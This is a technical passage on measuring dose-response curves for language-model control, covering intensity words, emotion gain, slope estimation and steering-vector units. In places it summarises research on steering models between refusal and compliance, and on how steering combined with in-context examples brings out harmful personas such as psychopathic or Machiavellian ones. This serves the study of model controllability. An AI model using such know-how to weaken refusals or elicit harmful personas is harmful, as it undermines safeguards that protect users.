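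Tabach had sorted the words into six tiers of strength, and Spearman's ρ between tier and output was 0.845. In a calculation from the medians, merging the four weakest words, which span two tiers, lowers ρ from 1 only to about 0.97. Moving "moderately" just below them lowers it to about 0.85. One word out of place by 0.05 therefore lowers ρ far more than four words that have become interchangeable. "Dramatically" and "drastically" share a tier, so merging them doesn't lower ρ. Their merger isn't evidence of a plateau either, because Tabach didn't rank one above the other.

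The merging became much worse when the prompt stated the current share of time and asked for an increase. When the stated share was 0 or 5 per cent, the strong words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weak ones, and ρ was above 0.91. At 50 per cent, the gap was 5 points. At 75 per cent, all ten words gave a median of 80 per cent and ρ fell to about zero. Rank correlation revealed the merging in this case because it covered the entire scale.

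When the starting share was 89 per cent, the model made a small increase in all 30 runs for each of the weaker words. It never used the tool for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", but for "drastically" it usually raised the share to about 91 per cent. No average would describe these responses well, and a curve drawn only from the completed actions would omit most of the strong requests.

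Tabach chose the order of the words without testing it on people, who may also treat "slightly" and "marginally" as equivalent. Tabach also didn't test the instruction without an intensity word, so 0.50 may be this model's response to any request for "more". Raising the temperature to 0.7, a more usual setting, changed little, with six distinct medians and a ρ of 0.834.

### Gain as a measure of compression

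When the request and the response use the same numeric scale, a single number can measure the compression. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, asked models for text with a given valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is), each from −1 to 1. They fixed the prompt, varied the requested value, and had a separate scoring model estimate the value of each output. Their measure is the *gain*, which is the slope of the best-fitting straight line for each prompt, averaged over prompts:

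gain = mean over prompts of Σ(t − t̄)(a − ā) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is the requested value, a is the value achieved, and t̄ and ā are their averages over the sweep. A gain of 1 means each additional unit requested adds one unit of response. A gain of 0 means the response has no upward or downward trend.

Llama 3.1 8B had a gain of 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. A request for the most positive tone (+1) produced text that scored about 0.19. Yet on the same valence sweep, Pearson's r was 0.94 and Spearman's ρ was 0.84.

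These figures are compatible because correlation ignores the scale of the response. For a single prompt, the slope, or gain, equals Pearson's r times the standard deviation of the achieved values, divided by that of the requested values. With an r of 0.94, a gain of 0.26 implies that the standard deviation of the achieved values was roughly 28 per cent of that of the requested values.

A high r does not by itself show proportional control. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, prompted models with numeric trait values from 0 to 90, in steps of ten, and gave them personality questionnaires. Most values of r exceeded 0.85, which they interpreted as "successful proportional control". Their plots of score against assigned value are better evidence of whether control was proportional. The sweep stops at 90 on a scale of 100, so it leaves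 out the strongest request.

Dividing each shift in the personality study by the maximum of 4 gives something close to gain. For openness, the ratio is 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and 0.83 for GPT-4o. For extraversion, it is 0.61 for the smaller Flan-PaLM model, 0.98 for the larger one, and 0.20 for Mistral 7B Instruct. This calculation treats "extremely extraverted" as a request for a perfect score of 5, which is debatable. Steering strength has no natural target value, so the slope for a steering vector has no ideal value of 1.

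Gain doesn't describe the shape of the curve. With requests of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, a model whose responses follow a straight line through zero with a slope of 0.26 has a gain of 0.26. A model that reaches 0.217 at a request of 0.5 and stays there at 1, with the mirror image on the negative side, has the same gain, even though raising the request from 0.5 to 1 doesn't change its response.

Kim and Khalid attribute the low gain to their training method, direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely. For each prompt and requested emotion, the original model wrote several candidate answers, and the preferred one was whichever scored closer to the request. On average, even the most extreme candidate for a prompt had a valence of only about 0.22 in either direction and an arousal of about 0.13. The candidates hardly ever included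 strongly emotional answers, so the training could not favour them. The requests used in training also came from ordinary text, most of which is emotionally neutral.

The compressed response wasn't caused by the model having trouble reading a numeric request in the prompt. Replacing the written request with a learned internal signal didn't help, and the gain for valence with that signal was at most 0.21.

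To remedy this, they spread the training requests evenly over the whole range and sampled more candidates (16 per request) with more randomness. Spreading the requests alone raised the gain for valence from 0.26 to 0.33. Both changes together raised it to 0.40, averaged over three training runs, and doubled the response to a request of +1 to about 0.38. A second model, Qwen3 8B, reached 0.44.

When asked to respond with a valence of 0.44 to news of an autism breakthrough, the first version of Llama called it "a very encouraging development" and scored 0.23. The retrained version began "I'm thrilled to hear" and scored 0.37. Llama became slightly less accurate on ordinary, milder requests after retraining.

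For arousal, the same remedy left Llama's gain at 0.14, with large differences between training runs. The candidates' arousal had barely increased either, which fits the proposed cause. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because Kim and Khalid changed the requests, the randomness and the number of candidates. In a single training run, changing the requests alone produced half of the improvement in valence.

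The scoring model may also explain part of the low gain. A model trained to predict ratings of mostly neutral text tends to give estimates too close to the middle, so an output could seem more emotional to readers than its score suggests. Kim and Khalid found the same undershoot with a second scoring model, but their evaluation relies on one collection of rated texts, and both scoring models may share its bias. They also didn't ask people to rate the outputs. The improvement from 0.26 to 0.40 is therefore better supported than the claim that a perfect model would score 1.

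### Small range, merged levels and a flat top

A response can be compressed in three ways without much effect on the correlation.

| Fault | What happens | Clearest case | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small range | The response rises but covers little of the available scale | Mistral 7B Instruct, extraversion: shift of 0.78 out of 4 | The shift between extremes, or the gain |
| Merged levels | Different requests produce the same response | Claude Haiku 4.5: four words, one median | A comparison of each pair of neighbouring levels |
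| Flat top | The highest requests add nothing | None of the four studies establishes one | The size of the last few steps, with their uncertainty |

A small range, merged levels and a flat top can occur separately. A response can rise in tiny, equal steps up to the last level, which gives it a small range but no merged levels or flat top. Claude Haiku 4.5 merged the weakest words but still distinguished some of the stronger ones. A model can also cover nearly the whole scale by the middle of the sweep and then level off, in which case the shift between the extremes still looks excellent.

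The remedy depends on the type of compression. If levels merge in the lower part of the scale, a developer can drop or reword the duplicates without loss. If the range is small but the curve is still rising at the end, a stronger instruction or a larger steering strength may extend the range. If the top is flat, a stronger dose of the same kind won't help, and the developer needs another method.

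A developer choosing between a stronger dose and another method needs measurements near the top of the scale, which the four studies mostly lack. Labroo and colleagues reduced each set of texts to ranks. Kim and Khalid summarised valence with one slope, although they also plotted the curve. Tabach's two strongest words belong to the same tier. GPT-4o mini's openness ended at 3.38, but the published tables lack the medians for levels 7 and 8, so readers can't tell whether it had already stopped rising or would have gone higher with a stronger prompt.

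## Estimating the local slope and choosing its unit

Whether a curve is still rising at its last dose depends on its slope there. The local slope at dose d is the derivative of the response curve f:

f′(d) = the limit of [f(d + δ) − f(d)] / δ as δ shrinks to zero

The average slope of a dose-response curve f between doses a and b is [f(b) − f(a)] / (b − a). This equals the local slope at every dose if f is a straight line, but if f bends, it can be far from the local slope at most of the doses tested.

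Curve B from earlier, 10 + 80d²/(d² + 4) at doses 1 to 9, rises by 24 points in its first step and 0.9 in its last. Its local slope is 640d/(d² + 4)², which is 25.6 points per level at dose 1, 3.8 at dose 5 and 0.8 at dose 9. The average slope from end to end is 7.5, and the least-squares slope (the slope of the best-fitting straight line) is 6.5. A developer who used the least-squares slope to predict the last step's gain would overestimate it about sevenfold.

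The least-squares slope is lower than 7.5 because it weights the steps unequally. With n evenly spaced doses, it is a weighted average of the n − 1 steps, and the weight of step j is proportional to j(n − j). With nine doses, each of the two middle steps counts 2.5 times as much as the first or the last. The last step has only a fifteenth of the total weight, so fitting a line is a poor way to learn about the top dose. If the last step of curve B had added 24 points instead of 0.9, the slope would have risen only from 6.5 to 8.1.

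### Estimating the slope at one dose

The simplest estimate is the difference between the mean responses at neighbouring doses, divided by the distance between the doses. If the answers at the two doses are independent, its standard error is

√(s₁²/m₁ + s₂²/m₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

where s is the standard deviation of the answers at a dose and m is their number. With 100 answers per dose and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 4.2 points per level. That is small enough to detect curve B's first step of 24 points. For the last step, the 95 per cent interval would typically run from about −7 to +9, which is compatible with a plateau, a reversal or a substantial rise. Reducing the standard error to half the size of that step would take more than 8,000 answers at each of the two doses.

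Asking the same questions at every dose lets the researcher calculate the difference within each question. If answers to the same question at neighbouring doses correlate at 0.75, this halves the standard error to 2.1. Neighbouring differences still share the mean at the dose between them. If the mean at dose 5 is too high by chance, the step up to it looks too steep and the next step too flat, which can look like the start of a plateau.

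A difference assumes nothing about the curve's form, but it estimates the average slope over the gap between two doses. Local linear regression uses more of the data. To estimate the slope at dose d₀, the researcher chooses a window around it, gives the doses in the window weights (often larger ones near d₀), and finds the a and b that minimise

Σ w(d − d₀) × [y − a − b(d − d₀)]²

The slope estimate b assumes that the curve is nearly straight within the window. A wider window includes more answers, which reduces the noise, but it also includes more of the bend.

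A spline is a chain of cubic curves joined so that the value, slope and curvature match at every join. A smoothing spline minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ∫f″(x)²dx, which grows as the curve bends more. A larger λ gives a smoother curve, and software usually picks λ by testing how well the curve predicts answers left out of the fit. The spline is a weighted sum of known functions, so its derivative is the sum of their derivatives with the same weights. The uncertainty in those weights gives a standard error for the slope at any dose.

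Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a band that is valid for one dose chosen in advance. A researcher who scans the whole band for the dose where the slope reaches zero needs a wider one. A common way to build it is to simulate many sets of weights from their estimated distribution, record the largest standardised error along each simulated slope curve, and use the 95th percentile of those errors in place of 1.96. Neither band fully accounts for the error that arises when smoothing flattens a real bend.

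All of these estimates are weakest at the top dose, where there are data on only one side. The table shows several of them for curve B, again with 100 independent answers per dose and a standard deviation of 30. The lines weight every dose in the window equally.

| Slope wanted at | Method | Estimate without noise | True slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 5 | Line through doses 3 to 7 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
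| Dose 9 | Difference between doses 8 and 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Dose 9 | Line through doses 7 to 9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Dose 9 | Line through doses 5 to 9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dose 9 | Parabola through doses 7 to 9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.6 |

A line fitted to five doses estimates the slope as precisely at dose 9 as at dose 5, but the estimate at dose 9 is more than twice the true slope because it measures the slope around dose 7. Fitting a parabola removes most of that error but makes the standard error very large. A smoothing spline doesn't solve the problem, because its curvature is zero at the first and last doses whatever the shape of the true curve there.

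Strong steering can also reduce the number of usable answers. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* used about 200 questions per dose but fitted its curves only to coherent answers. This left eight paired answers at the worst dose for one combination of model and behaviour in its main analysis. Reducing the sample from 200 answers to eight makes the standard error five times as large.

### The steerability score

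Some studies use a single slope to score how well a steering vector works. In the best-known example, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested vectors for 40 behaviours on two models. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and averaged the logit difference between the two answers at each strength. They then fitted a least-squares line to the seven averages and called its slope the *steerability*. They preferred the logit difference to the probability of an answer because they expected it to respond more linearly.

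As with gain, a plateau lowers this score but can't be identified from the score alone. Suppose the logit difference rises in equal steps up to a strength of 0.5 and then stays flat to 1.5. The six steps have weights in the ratio 6, 10, 12, 12, 10 and 6, so flattening the last two lowers the slope by 16/56, or 29 per cent. A vector with no plateau whose effect was 29 per cent weaker at every strength would get the same score.

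Tan and colleagues found similar overall trends in steerability for other ranges of strength. That supports their use of the score to compare behaviours. It is weaker evidence about the shape of each curve, because behaviours can keep their order even if all the curves flatten. The line also summarises an average over questions, some of which respond in the wrong direction.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses the score to rank 36 behaviours from most to least steerable, and shows that a behaviour ranks higher when its training examples would move activations in similar directions. Ranks are enough to show this, but they omit the size of each slope.

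The ranking also depends on the length of the vectors. Activation differences that point in different directions partly cancel out when they are averaged into a vector. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The study describes the individual differences as similar in length across behaviours, so a strength of 1 pushed activations less than half as far for the least steerable behaviours as for the most steerable. The gap in steerability might therefore be smaller if behaviours were compared at equal push. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, because a short vector is a result of the disagreement the study describes.

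Comparing slopes between two settings is just as sensitive to dose. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* measured the effect of steering in ordinary chat and in agents that use tools, then divided one effect by the other at each dose. Because the dose is the same in both settings, this is also the ratio of the average slopes from zero to that dose. For Llama 3.1 8B the ratio ran from 0.07 to 1.11, and for one of the Qwen2.5 7B experiments from 10.05 to 0.84. In all five cases that could be scored, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so whether steering was stronger in agents depended on the dose. The fitted curves ended at almost the same level in both settings and differed mainly in the dose needed to get there, two properties that a single slope can't separate.

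### A high R² can include a plateau

One safeguard is to report a slope only when a straight line fits well. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models towards each of five kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, and measured the change with a moral questionnaire. They reported one slope for each of the 70 combinations of model and concern. Of these, 68 passed their filter, which required a positive slope with a p-value of at most 0.05 and an R² (the share of the variation in responses that the line explains) of at least 0.90.

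Requiring an R² of at least 0.90 rules out a strong bend. Curve B, with an R² of 0.78, would fail. But the responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 at nine evenly spaced doses have an R² of 0.953 and a fitted slope of 0.82 per level, even though the response doesn't rise over the last two steps. R² stays high because the line's errors are small compared with the total rise from 1 to 7. It doesn't measure whether the errors form a pattern, as they do here, with the line too low at dose 7 and too high at dose 9.

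The same thing can happen on the seven-strength grid that Yu and colleagues used (−0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20). A response that rises in a straight line up to 0.10 and then stays flat would have an R² of about 0.93. The filter therefore can't show that a strength of 0.20 had any more effect than 0.10.

For each model and concern, Yu and colleagues tried every layer and chose the steepest of those that passed the filter. The figure of 68 therefore counts the combinations for which at least one layer gave a nearly straight response, which is easier to achieve than a straight response at a layer chosen beforehand. Yu and colleagues also calculated the questionnaire scores from the probabilities of the answer options, so the scores contain no sampling noise, and the gap between an R² of 0.95 and 1 comes almost entirely from real departures from the line.

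Yu and colleagues deliberately kept the range narrow, stopping at 0.20 because stronger pushes began to damage general ability. Within that range, scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. Many smooth curves look straight over such small pushes, so one slope may be a fair summary there, but it shouldn't be extended to stronger pushes.

### Testing for lack of fit

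If each dose has repeated responses, the researcher can check more directly whether the mean responses differ from the line by more than the variation among responses at the same dose would explain.

The lack-of-fit test splits the squared errors around the line into two parts. One comes from individual responses y scattering around the mean ȳ at their own dose, and the other from those means missing the line's prediction ŷ. With m responses at each of n doses, the test statistic is

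F = [mΣ(ȳ − ŷ)² / (n − 2)] / [Σ(y − ȳ)² / (mn − n)]

The sum in the numerator is over doses, and the sum in the denominator is over all responses. If the true curve is a straight line, F should be near 1.

Suppose the nine means are again 1 to 7, then 7 and 7, and individual responses have a standard deviation of 2. With 20 responses per dose, F is 1.4, below the 5 per cent threshold of about 2.1, so the test doesn't detect the plateau. With 100 per dose, F is 7.1 and p is far below 0.001. R² calculated from the means is 0.953 in both cases. Passing a lack-of-fit test is reassuring only if the sweep was large enough to detect a bend that matters.

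The repeats also have to vary in the way the researcher cares about. Running one prompt 100 times at temperature zero may give 100 identical answers and make even a trivial bend look significant. Different questions are better repeats for generalising to new questions. If the same questions appear at every dose, the answers aren't independent, and the analysis should treat each question as a group or resample whole questions. A significant result shows that the curve isn't straight, but not where it bends. A plot of the errors against dose usually shows the location.

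### Intensity words have no built-in unit

Estimating a slope requires a unit of dose, and graded wordings don't have one. Suppose four wordings, from "slightly" to "extremely", produce mean ratings of 20, 40, 50 and 55. If the researcher labels them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the slopes are 20, 10 and 5 points per level, and the curve seems to level off. If the labels are 1, 5, 7 and 8, the slope is 5 throughout and the curve is a straight line. Both sets of labels put the words in the same order, and the sweep gives no reason to prefer either.

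Any strictly increasing sweep can be plotted as a straight line by labelling each wording with its own mean response. The differences between named wordings, such as the five points that "extremely" adds to "very", are the same under any labels.

If a slope is needed, the spacing between phrases has to come from outside the sweep. A researcher could ask people to rate each phrase's intensity from 0 to 100 and use the average ratings as doses. The slope would then be in points of response per point of human-rated intensity. Numeric requests are easier when they use the same scale as the response, as with the gain in emotional control.

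### What one unit of steering strength means

Adding αv moves the activations by α times the length of v, so one unit of the steering strength α moves them farther when v is longer. The slope per unit of α is the slope per unit of distance moved, multiplied by the length of v. Doubling the length of v therefore doubles the slope per unit of α without improving the direction.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) measured how much the choice of unit matters for vectors that control refusal. It scaled all the vectors to the same length and found the lowest dose that flipped the model between refusing and complying. That dose varied little between vectors. But the original vectors for Llama 3.1 8B ranged in length from 2.4 to 5.4, and in their raw units the median dose on a set of harmful requests ranged from 0.87 to 2.49. Without rescaling, the longer vectors would have looked more efficient just because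 they were longer.

When Tan and colleagues compared vectors extracted from different versions of a prompt, they scaled them all to the length of the baseline vector. For different behaviours and layers they kept the natural lengths, reasoning that a strength of 1 would then always mean one average difference between texts with and without the behaviour. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) also used the natural length as its unit when steering a model that assesses hazards in images. Its vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, while the activations they were added to had lengths of about 244 to 391. Using the activation length as the unit would have made a strength of 1 about seven times as large, enough to produce broken text.

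Activation size also differs between layers, so a grid that works at one layer may be far too strong at another. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the same grid of strengths at several layers of Gemma 2 2B to find the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They multiplied each strength by the typical size of the layer's activations, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Each grid unit therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24, and slopes per grid unit would not have been comparable between the two layers. The text at layer 24 became so incoherent that they excluded the layer from their main analysis.

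### Dose relative to the activations

A common remedy is to express the push as a fraction of the activation it changes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own activation h:

h + α‖h‖v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. At α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the activation. Yu and colleagues instead divided the strength by the average activation length at the layer, which they measured on 10,000 web documents. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a similar ratio based on unsteered activations. With an average, every token receives the same push, whereas with the token's own length, tokens with large activations receive a larger one. A relative strength of 0.2 is therefore not quite the same dose in all three studies.

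The relative unit has its own bias, towards later layers. If r is the average activation length at a layer, the slope per relative unit is r times the slope per unit of distance. Activations usually get longer with depth, so later layers get steeper relative slopes even if the same absolute push has the same effect. If two layers have equal absolute slopes but average activation lengths of 75 and 188, their relative slopes differ by a factor of 2.5. Yu and colleagues therefore chose the best layer within each model by absolute slope and used relative slope only to compare models.

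The relative strength used in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* has the same geometric meaning in every layer and model, but equal relative pushes can affect behaviour differently. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* tested this by comparing half-maximal doses across six combinations of model and behaviour. In raw units, the largest dose was 479 times the smallest. Dividing by activation length reduced the ratio to 21.7, still above the limit of 10 that the study set in advance for calling the doses comparable. Without Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 2.7. Relative doses are better than raw ones for comparing models, but a difference in relative slope between two models may still reflect the scale as well as the behaviour.

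### How a logarithmic dose moves the bend

Researchers can also plot the response against the logarithm of the dose, so that equal distances on the axis represent equal ratios. The slope then measures the change in response per doubling of the dose. Curve B looks quite different on the two scales.

| Change in dose | Change in response | Slope per unit of dose | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
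| 1 to 2 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 4 to 8 | 11.3 | 2.8 | 11.3 |

On the ordinary scale, the curve starts to bend after dose 2. The same responses plotted on the logarithmic scale lie on a straight line at doses 1, 2 and 4, and the curve bends after dose 4. A claim that a curve "starts to flatten at dose 2" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

A logarithmic dose scale is practical for steering because multiplying every dose by a constant, such as the length of the vector, moves the curve sideways without changing its slope per doubling. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the half-maximal dose was 886 units lower in agents than in chat for Gemma 3 12B, and 12 units lower in one of the Qwen2.5 7B experiments. In both cases, the agent dose was about 62 per cent of the chat dose, so the shifts are nearly identical on a logarithmic scale.

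However, a logarithmic dose axis cannot show zero or negative strengths, so it leaves out the unsteered baseline. Adding a small constant to every dose restores the baseline, but the choice of constant moves the bend again. Measuring the slope per doubling also suits some decisions better than others. At dose 9, one more unit would add about 0.7 points to curve B and doubling the dose to 18 would add 2.8, but the larger gain is irrelevant if the text becomes incoherent at dose 12.

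Changing the unit of dose can change the size of the slope, the dose at which it is steepest and the place where the curve seems to bend. If the new unit keeps the doses in order and doesn't stretch or squeeze the scale without limit at any dose, a slope of exactly zero stays zero, a falling curve still falls, and the difference in response between two particular doses stays the same. Readers can convert between units if the report of a steering sweep gives the raw strengths, the layer, the length of the vector and the typical length of the activations.

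## Which mathematical form the curve takes

A local slope describes the curve at one dose. A formula fitted to the whole sweep also predicts responses between and beyond the tested doses, but at high doses those predictions may depend more on the choice of formula than on the data.

### The candidate forms

| Form | Mean response at dose d | Behaviour at high doses |
|---|---|---|
| Line | E₀ + sd | Rises at a constant rate without limit |
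| Broken line | E₀ + s × min(d, d*) | Exactly flat from dose d* |
| Emax | E₀ + Emax × d / (ED50 + d) | Rises slowly towards a ceiling |
| Hill (sigmoid Emax) | E₀ + Emax × dʰ / (ED50ʰ + dʰ) | Rises towards a ceiling, sooner if h is large |
| Logistic | E₀ + Emax / (1 + exp((ED50 − d)/w)) | Rises quickly towards a ceiling |
| Tanh | C + A × tanh((d − ED50)/(2w)) | Same as the logistic |
| Quadratic | E₀ + β₁d + β₂d² | If β₂ is negative, peaks at −β₁/(2β₂), then falls ever faster |
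| Beta | E₀ + Emax × B × (d/S)^δ₁ × (1 − d/S)^δ₂ | Peaks at S × δ₁/(δ₁ + δ₂), then returns to baseline at dose S |

R Documentation's *Built-in dose-response models in DoseFinding*, a manual page for drug-trial software, lists all of these except the broken line and the tanh curve. E₀ is the baseline, except in the logistic, where it is the level the curve approaches at very low doses. A line has slope s, as does a broken line up to its break at d*. Emax is the maximum rise above E₀, and ED50 is the dose that produces half of that rise.

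The exponent h sets the steepness of a Hill curve at ED50. The curve is a plain Emax curve when h = 1, steepest at dose zero, and becomes S-shaped when h is above 1. Wang, Zhang and Tiwari (2025), in *The benefit of dose-exposure-response modeling in the estimation of dose-response relationship*, say h is often difficult to estimate, and they did not try to estimate it accurately from a handful of doses.

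In the logistic, w sets the width of the S. The tanh curve is the logistic written differently, because 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) = ½ + ½ tanh(x/2). C is the response halfway up, and A is half the distance from bottom to top. A Hill curve is also a logistic if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the dose, so choosing between them partly means choosing a dose scale. The logistic is the practical choice for sweeps that include negative steering strengths, because a negative dose has no logarithm.

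The quadratic and the beta curve can both rise and fall. In the quadratic, β₁ is the slope at dose zero and β₂ sets the bend. Its peak is symmetric, so a steep rise forces an equally steep fall and can create a false peak. In the beta curve, δ₁ and δ₂ shape the two sides separately, and B is a constant that makes Emax the height of the peak. The researcher fixes S, the dose at which the curve returns to baseline, in advance. The software's default is 1.2 times the highest dose, so with a top dose of 10, the fitted curve returns to baseline at dose 12 regardless of the data.

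Fitting a straight line assumes that the response never plateaus, while fitting an Emax, Hill or logistic curve assumes that it approaches a ceiling and never reverses. The software will report an estimated ceiling even if the response was still rising at the highest dose, so the estimate alone is not evidence that a ceiling exists.

### Forms that agree in the middle and differ at the top

Suppose a sweep covers doses 2 to 6 and uses a score with no fixed maximum. All five of these curves would describe it about equally well:

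- line: 12.8 + 9.3d
- broken line: 12.8 + 9.3 × min(d, 7)
- logistic: 10 + 80 / (1 + exp((4 − d)/2))
- Hill: 22.5 + 100d² / (6.5² + d²)
- quadratic: 4.4 + 14.1d − 0.6d²

| Dose | Line | Broken line | Logistic | Hill | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| 3 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 59.9 |
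| 6 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| 12 | 124.4 | 77.9 | 88.6 | 99.8 | 87.2 |
| 16 | 161.6 | 77.9 | 89.8 | 108.3 | 76.4 |

At the tested doses, the curves never differ by more than 1.3 points. With 100 answers per dose and a standard deviation of 30, each mean has a standard error of 3 points, so the data are too noisy to distinguish the curves. At dose 16, which was not tested, their predictions range from 76 to 162.

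The parameters also differ. The logistic has a ceiling of 90 and a half-maximal dose of 4, while the Hill curve has a ceiling of 122.5 and a half-maximal dose of 6.5. The line and the broken line are identical up to dose 7, so no amount of data from doses 2 to 6 could distinguish them.

An S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, and the features that distinguish the mathematical forms are in the tails. If the sweep of steering intensities doesn't reach the upper tail, only a theory of how steering works can give a reason to prefer one form over another.

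### Steering as a constant shift in log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues derive a logistic curve from an assumption about how models store concepts. The odds of an outcome are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The assumption is that a concept, such as a persona, corresponds to a direction in the activations. In that case, a weighted sum can read the concept's log-odds off the activations h:

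log-odds = w · h + constant

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation. Adding αv to h therefore adds α(w · v) to the log-odds. Since w · v does not depend on the prompt, each unit of steering strength adds the same amount, a. If the log-odds without steering are L, the odds with steering are the exponential of L + aα, and the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L + aα)))

If a behaviour has an unsteered probability of 0.05 and its log-odds rise by a = 1.5 per unit of strength, each unit multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and strengths 0 to 4 give probabilities of 0.05, 0.19, 0.51, 0.83 and 0.96. The local slope of the probability curve is a × p × (1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and close to zero at either end. The curve flattens because of the probability scale, since the log-odds keep rising at the same rate.

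Examples in the prompt enter the same sum. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for how strongly the evidence favours the concept. Bigelow and colleagues treat each earlier answer that fits the persona as evidence. If every example counted equally, N examples would add an amount proportional to N, but previous research had found diminishing returns. The full formula therefore uses a power of N:

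log-odds = b + aα + γNᶜ

The constant b is the log-odds with neither steering nor examples, γ is the weight of the examples, and c is an exponent below 1. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which takes

N* = (−(b + aα)/γ)^(1/c)

examples. With invented values of b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and c = 0.5, that is 36 examples without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. A modest change in strength can therefore sharply reduce the number of examples that a user needs to bring out an unwanted persona.

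To test the formula, they asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. They combined 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10 with 25 numbers of examples. They fitted a, b, γ and c to average behaviour over a restricted range of strengths, then predicted the results at strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the observed probabilities at an average r of 0.98 across the five personas, and r was 0.97 for the transition point N*.

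The formula did about as well on Qwen 2.5 7B (0.98), Gemma 2 9B (0.97) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.98). It reached 0.96 on a task where the examples taught the model to swap sentiment labels, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science. Phi-4-mini showed no clear response to steering.

This is good evidence that the log-odds formula describes the middle of the curve, but weaker evidence that it describes the top, because most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit. A correlation over probabilities from near 0 to near 1 can also stay high despite small, systematic errors at one end.

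The formula fails at large strengths. The S-shape held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond those ranges, the probability of the matching answer drifted towards 0.5, even with very long prompts full of examples. The formula can't produce such a fall because its log-odds rise with every unit of strength.

A model that ignored the question would score 0.5. "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that gives "yes" the same probability every time, whether 0.1 or 0.9, averages 0.5.

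The fit to averages also doesn't show how individual questions behave. If each question switches abruptly from one answer to the other at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread in a bell shape, the average is a smooth S even though no single question follows one. Wang and colleagues point out that an average of logistic curves is also generally not logistic. If half of the questions switch around strength 1 and half around strength 5, the average is flat in between, which could look like the final plateau in a sweep that stops at 4.

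### Why one word can peak while the concept keeps rising

Taimeskhanov and colleagues start by analysing individual tokens. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that each context contains tokens from only one concept, and that the language model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that real text doesn't fit this simplified setting, but it makes an exact result possible.

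The score M(z) measures how much more likely token z is after texts that show the target concept than after comparison texts, as an average of log ratios. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

An invented three-token vocabulary shows the effect. The target concept is joy, for which "ecstatic" scores 2, "glad" scores 1 and "table" scores 0.

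| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 90% | 74% | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| "glad" | 9% | 20% | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| "ecstatic" | 1% | 6% | 26% | 60% | 84% |
| Both joy tokens together | 10% | 26% | 57% | 87% | 97% |

(Rounding explains why some columns don't add up exactly.) The probability of "glad" rises at first because it takes share from "table", then falls because it loses more to "ecstatic". The general rule is that a token's probability grows at a rate of

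p(z) × (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. Steering moves probability towards high-scoring tokens, so the average rises with strength. A token gains until the average overtakes its own score, which for "glad" happens at a strength of 2.25. A token with the highest score is never overtaken and keeps rising. One with the lowest score falls throughout, and all the others rise and then fall, with the target concept's tokens peaking later than the rest.

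The concept's total probability F behaves differently because exchanges between its own tokens cancel out. It grows at a rate of

F × (1 − F) × (average M of target tokens − average M of other tokens)

Target tokens always have the higher average, so F never falls. The factor F × (1 − F) produces an S-shape, as in the log-odds theory.

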